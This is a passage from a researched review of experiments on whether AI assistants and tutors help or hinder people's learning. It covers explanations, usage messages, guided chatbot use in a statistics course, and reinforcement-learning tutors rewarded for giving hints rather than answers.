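Unlike the Meal Assistant, this AI was wrong in 4 of its 14 recommendations. People followed its bad advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, so learning more about exercise didn't help them reject it.

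Unlike people with the Meal Assistant, people in this experiment learned from explanations even though they saw the recommended answer. The contrast in the explanations can't alone explain this, because Gajos and Mamykina also wrote theirs to include only what favoured one meal over the other. But Buçinca and colleagues named the rejected option, and their participants applied the same few principles 14 times, whereas each nutritional fact came up only once in practice. Either difference might explain why their participants learned.

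The two experiments offer little support for the common advice to attempt a problem before looking at the AI's answer. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who worked longer before asking for help improved slightly more, but they chose how long to work, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. When researchers made people choose an answer before seeing the AI's, there was no benefit in one experiment and an uncertain benefit in the other.

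### Changing how people use the model

Another approach tries to change what people ask the model for, rather than how it answers. In the fraction experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised either without AI or with an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers on request. Some of the people who had the assistant saw a short message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them how much help to ask for next time.

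The researchers also tried a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if she had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if she had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary value.

| Practice | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
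| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the answer to a problem, and multiplied the odds of solving a test problem by 1.51. Both results were statistically significant on preplanned one-sided tests. But the usual two-sided interval for the effect on test problems runs from 0.98 (practically no effect) to 2.33 (more than double the odds).

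People who saw the messages were as likely as others to ask for at least one answer, but less likely to keep asking. After asking for one answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't see the messages. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but didn't reliably reduce requests for answers or improve test scores.

People who used the assistant with the messages did about as well as people who had practised without AI. So the messages may have prevented a loss, but there is no sign that an assistant with messages teaches fractions better than ordinary practice. The messages would mainly help people who are going to use an assistant anyway.

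Access to the assistant alone had no significant effect on the test. The odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, so the effect could be a large loss or a large gain. If the assistant did less harm than the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments, that may be because fewer people used it for answers. Fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most of the AI group in Liu's second experiment said they mainly wanted answers.

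In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested guidance over a longer period, in a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without a model, and another could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. A third group used the same model after training in how to learn from it, with weekly reminders. These students were told to ask for reasoning and small hints, test themselves, and check what the model wrote. All students took their quizzes and final exam without help.

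On the last quiz, the guided students averaged 73%, the unrestricted students 57% and the students without a model 50%. The gap between guided and unrestricted use was 16.4 points (95% interval −0.4 to 32.8), compared with about 10 and 4 points on the other two quizzes after the training. On the final exam, two weeks after the last quiz, the gap was 14.2 points (95% interval −1.0 to 28.7). A gap that size would matter a great deal to a student, but with only 37 students in the analysis, the data are also consistent with no difference.

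The grouping makes these gaps hard to interpret. Amanlou and colleagues balanced the groups by hand using first-week scores instead of assigning students at random. After reading the students' chats, they moved two unrestricted students into the guided group because those students had used the model as if they had been trained. They also moved two guided students the other way. They made these changes before looking at the later scores, but a student who asks good questions without training may be a better student to begin with. Moving her would raise the guided group's average even if the training did nothing.

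The training probably changed how students used the model. Grouped as originally assigned, guided students followed 3.2 of the six rules on average, compared with 2.4 for unrestricted students. Guided students did not consistently score higher on practice assignments. They averaged about 6 points more than unrestricted students on the first assignment after the training and about 2 points more on the second. On the last one they averaged 52%, compared with 66% for unrestricted students, although they later did better on the quiz for the same topic.

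### Finding out whether you were right

An explanation may not help people much until they know whether the answer was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. For each result, they compared how well the person and the AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone.

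When people got explanations from the AI but never found out the correct answer, the human-AI team did worse than its better member by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people got both, the team did better by 0.30, though the interval includes zero. The difference between the two was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, finding out the correct answer made no clear difference.

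This evidence is correlational. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answers, and none randomly varied whether they did. Studies that give people the answers may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The results are also scores for the person and the AI together, so they don't measure unaided skill. A person who finds out after each case whether the AI was right may learn when to trust it, which would raise the team's score even if she got no better at the task herself.

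The meal experiments provide better evidence about unaided skill, because the researchers randomly assigned facts to the different kinds of help. In the second experiment, people always answered first and then saw an explanation. They improved by 0.35 when the explanation came with a verdict of right or wrong, but by 0.12 when the Meal Assistant's recommendation replaced the verdict. The explanations were worded the same, so the verdict may have made people more attentive.

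Other reasons are possible, since people knew the Meal Assistant could be wrong and had to decide whether to change their answer. A verdict without an explanation taught them little, so the benefit seems to come from having both. A chatbot can't always give a reliable verdict. It can check a solution to a quadratic by substitution, but it may be unable to verify a student's reading of a poem.

### Training a model to hold back the answer

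Developers can also train a model to explain itself to a weaker one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), which defined legibility by what a weaker checker can do, applied this approach to grade-school math. A stronger model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge. The researchers found a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions, and presented their method as one way to manage it.

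Later work has moved closer to teaching. In 2026, Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility, which requires the weaker model to reach the answer itself instead of judging a finished solution.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model to tutor a simulated student. The tutor was a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 10,000 mathematics problems, the two had eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and another model judged whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the answer. The reward for a conversation was

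r = r_sol + λ(r_ped − 1)

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. r_ped is 1 if every judgment of the conversation was favourable and 0 otherwise, so the tutor loses λ points if any judgment is unfavourable. Training made the tutor more likely to write replies like those in the conversations that scored above the average of the eight.

Suppose students always get a problem right when told the answer, and get it right half the time when given hints. The hints earn 0.5 and giving away the answer earns 1 − λ, so training favours the answer when λ is 0.25 (it earns 0.75) and the hints when λ is 0.75 (the answer earns 0.25). Hints that work with probability p earn more than the answer when p is greater than 1 − λ, so once λ reaches 1, even hints that hardly ever work earn more.

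The table shows how some of the trained tutors and other models did on 500 new problems. A different model judged whether they had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11 points | 29% |
| After training, λ = 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| After training, λ = 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
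| After training, λ = 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| After training, λ = 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 points | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 33 points | 35% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4 points | 1% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution nine times out of ten. A larger penalty (λ) generally made the tutor give away fewer solutions but also reduced the student's success, though tutors trained with λ at 1 and 1.25 gave away more solutions than the one at 0.75. With λ at 0.5, the small tutor raised the student's success rate nearly as much as GPT-4o did and gave away fewer solutions. One of the trained tutors also kept nearly all of its own mathematical ability, solving 73.6% of problems on a standard test, down from 75.4% before training.

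The researchers describe this as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But the first column doesn't measure learning, because the student retries the same problem with the conversation still available to it and can copy the answer if the tutor has given it away. Much of the fall from 36 points to 25 may therefore come from less copying, and a human student might learn more from the tutor with the lower figure.

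LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, almost never gave away a solution but hardly helped the simulated student succeed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much to help students who need more direct guidance. Alternatively, the simulated student may have been unable to use hints that would have helped a person.

A better reward would depend on whether the student model could solve a new problem of the same kind. The student model would still need the conversation during that test, because its weights stay fixed and it would otherwise do no better than before. The researchers acknowledge that a real test of learning would be delayed and involve transfer, and that they haven't tried their tutors on real students. So far, the results show that developers can train a tutor to give hints rather than answers, as Bastani's team got GPT-4 to do with instructions, but not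 that people learn more from the trained tutor.

### What better teaching costs

Help that teaches more can be less pleasant to use. In Buçinca's experiment, people who made their own choice before seeing the AI's comparison felt less competent and less free to decide for themselves than people who saw the comparison first. The researchers had expected people to feel that the AI was always pointing out their faults. But people felt freer with comparisons to a predicted mistake than with one-sided explanations. These comparisons also didn't detectably lower accuracy during practice, so help can teach more without being more frustrating.

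A company that chose between these designs by asking users would be unlikely to find the one that taught the most. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and people who enjoyed the task more tended to learn very slightly less.

Some designs also take longer. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people think harder about AI advice slowed them down. A school may accept this because learning is the purpose, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not, even if slower decisions today would make her better at diagnosis next year. In the Tehran course, guided students reported spending about 87 minutes on each practice assignment and unrestricted students about 72, but this difference could be due to chance.

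Students can also avoid a tutor that won't give them answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites earlier work in which users got around such restrictions when unrestricted help was available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that favour guiding questions, but a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chat. Messages about how she is using the assistant don't give her that reason to leave, because the assistant still gives her the answer.

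A tutor who withholds answers risks hurting beginners most. If our student has never seen anyone complete the square, asking her what to add to both sides probably won't help her, and a full worked solution may be a better start. *Designing Against Deskilling* also cites a study in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system.

Even people with the same knowledge may not benefit equally. When the Meal Assistant gave only explanations, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved by 0.39 and others by 0.26. The two groups didn't differ detectably when they read an explanation after giving their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar gap with their contrastive explanations. People who were more willing to consider other views scored 52% on the final test, and others scored 42%.

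A human tutor can show a beginner the whole method, then give her less help as she improves. Dinucu-Jianu's reward doesn't encourage this directly, because the penalty for giving away an answer is the same whether the student is seeing her first quadratic or her fiftieth.
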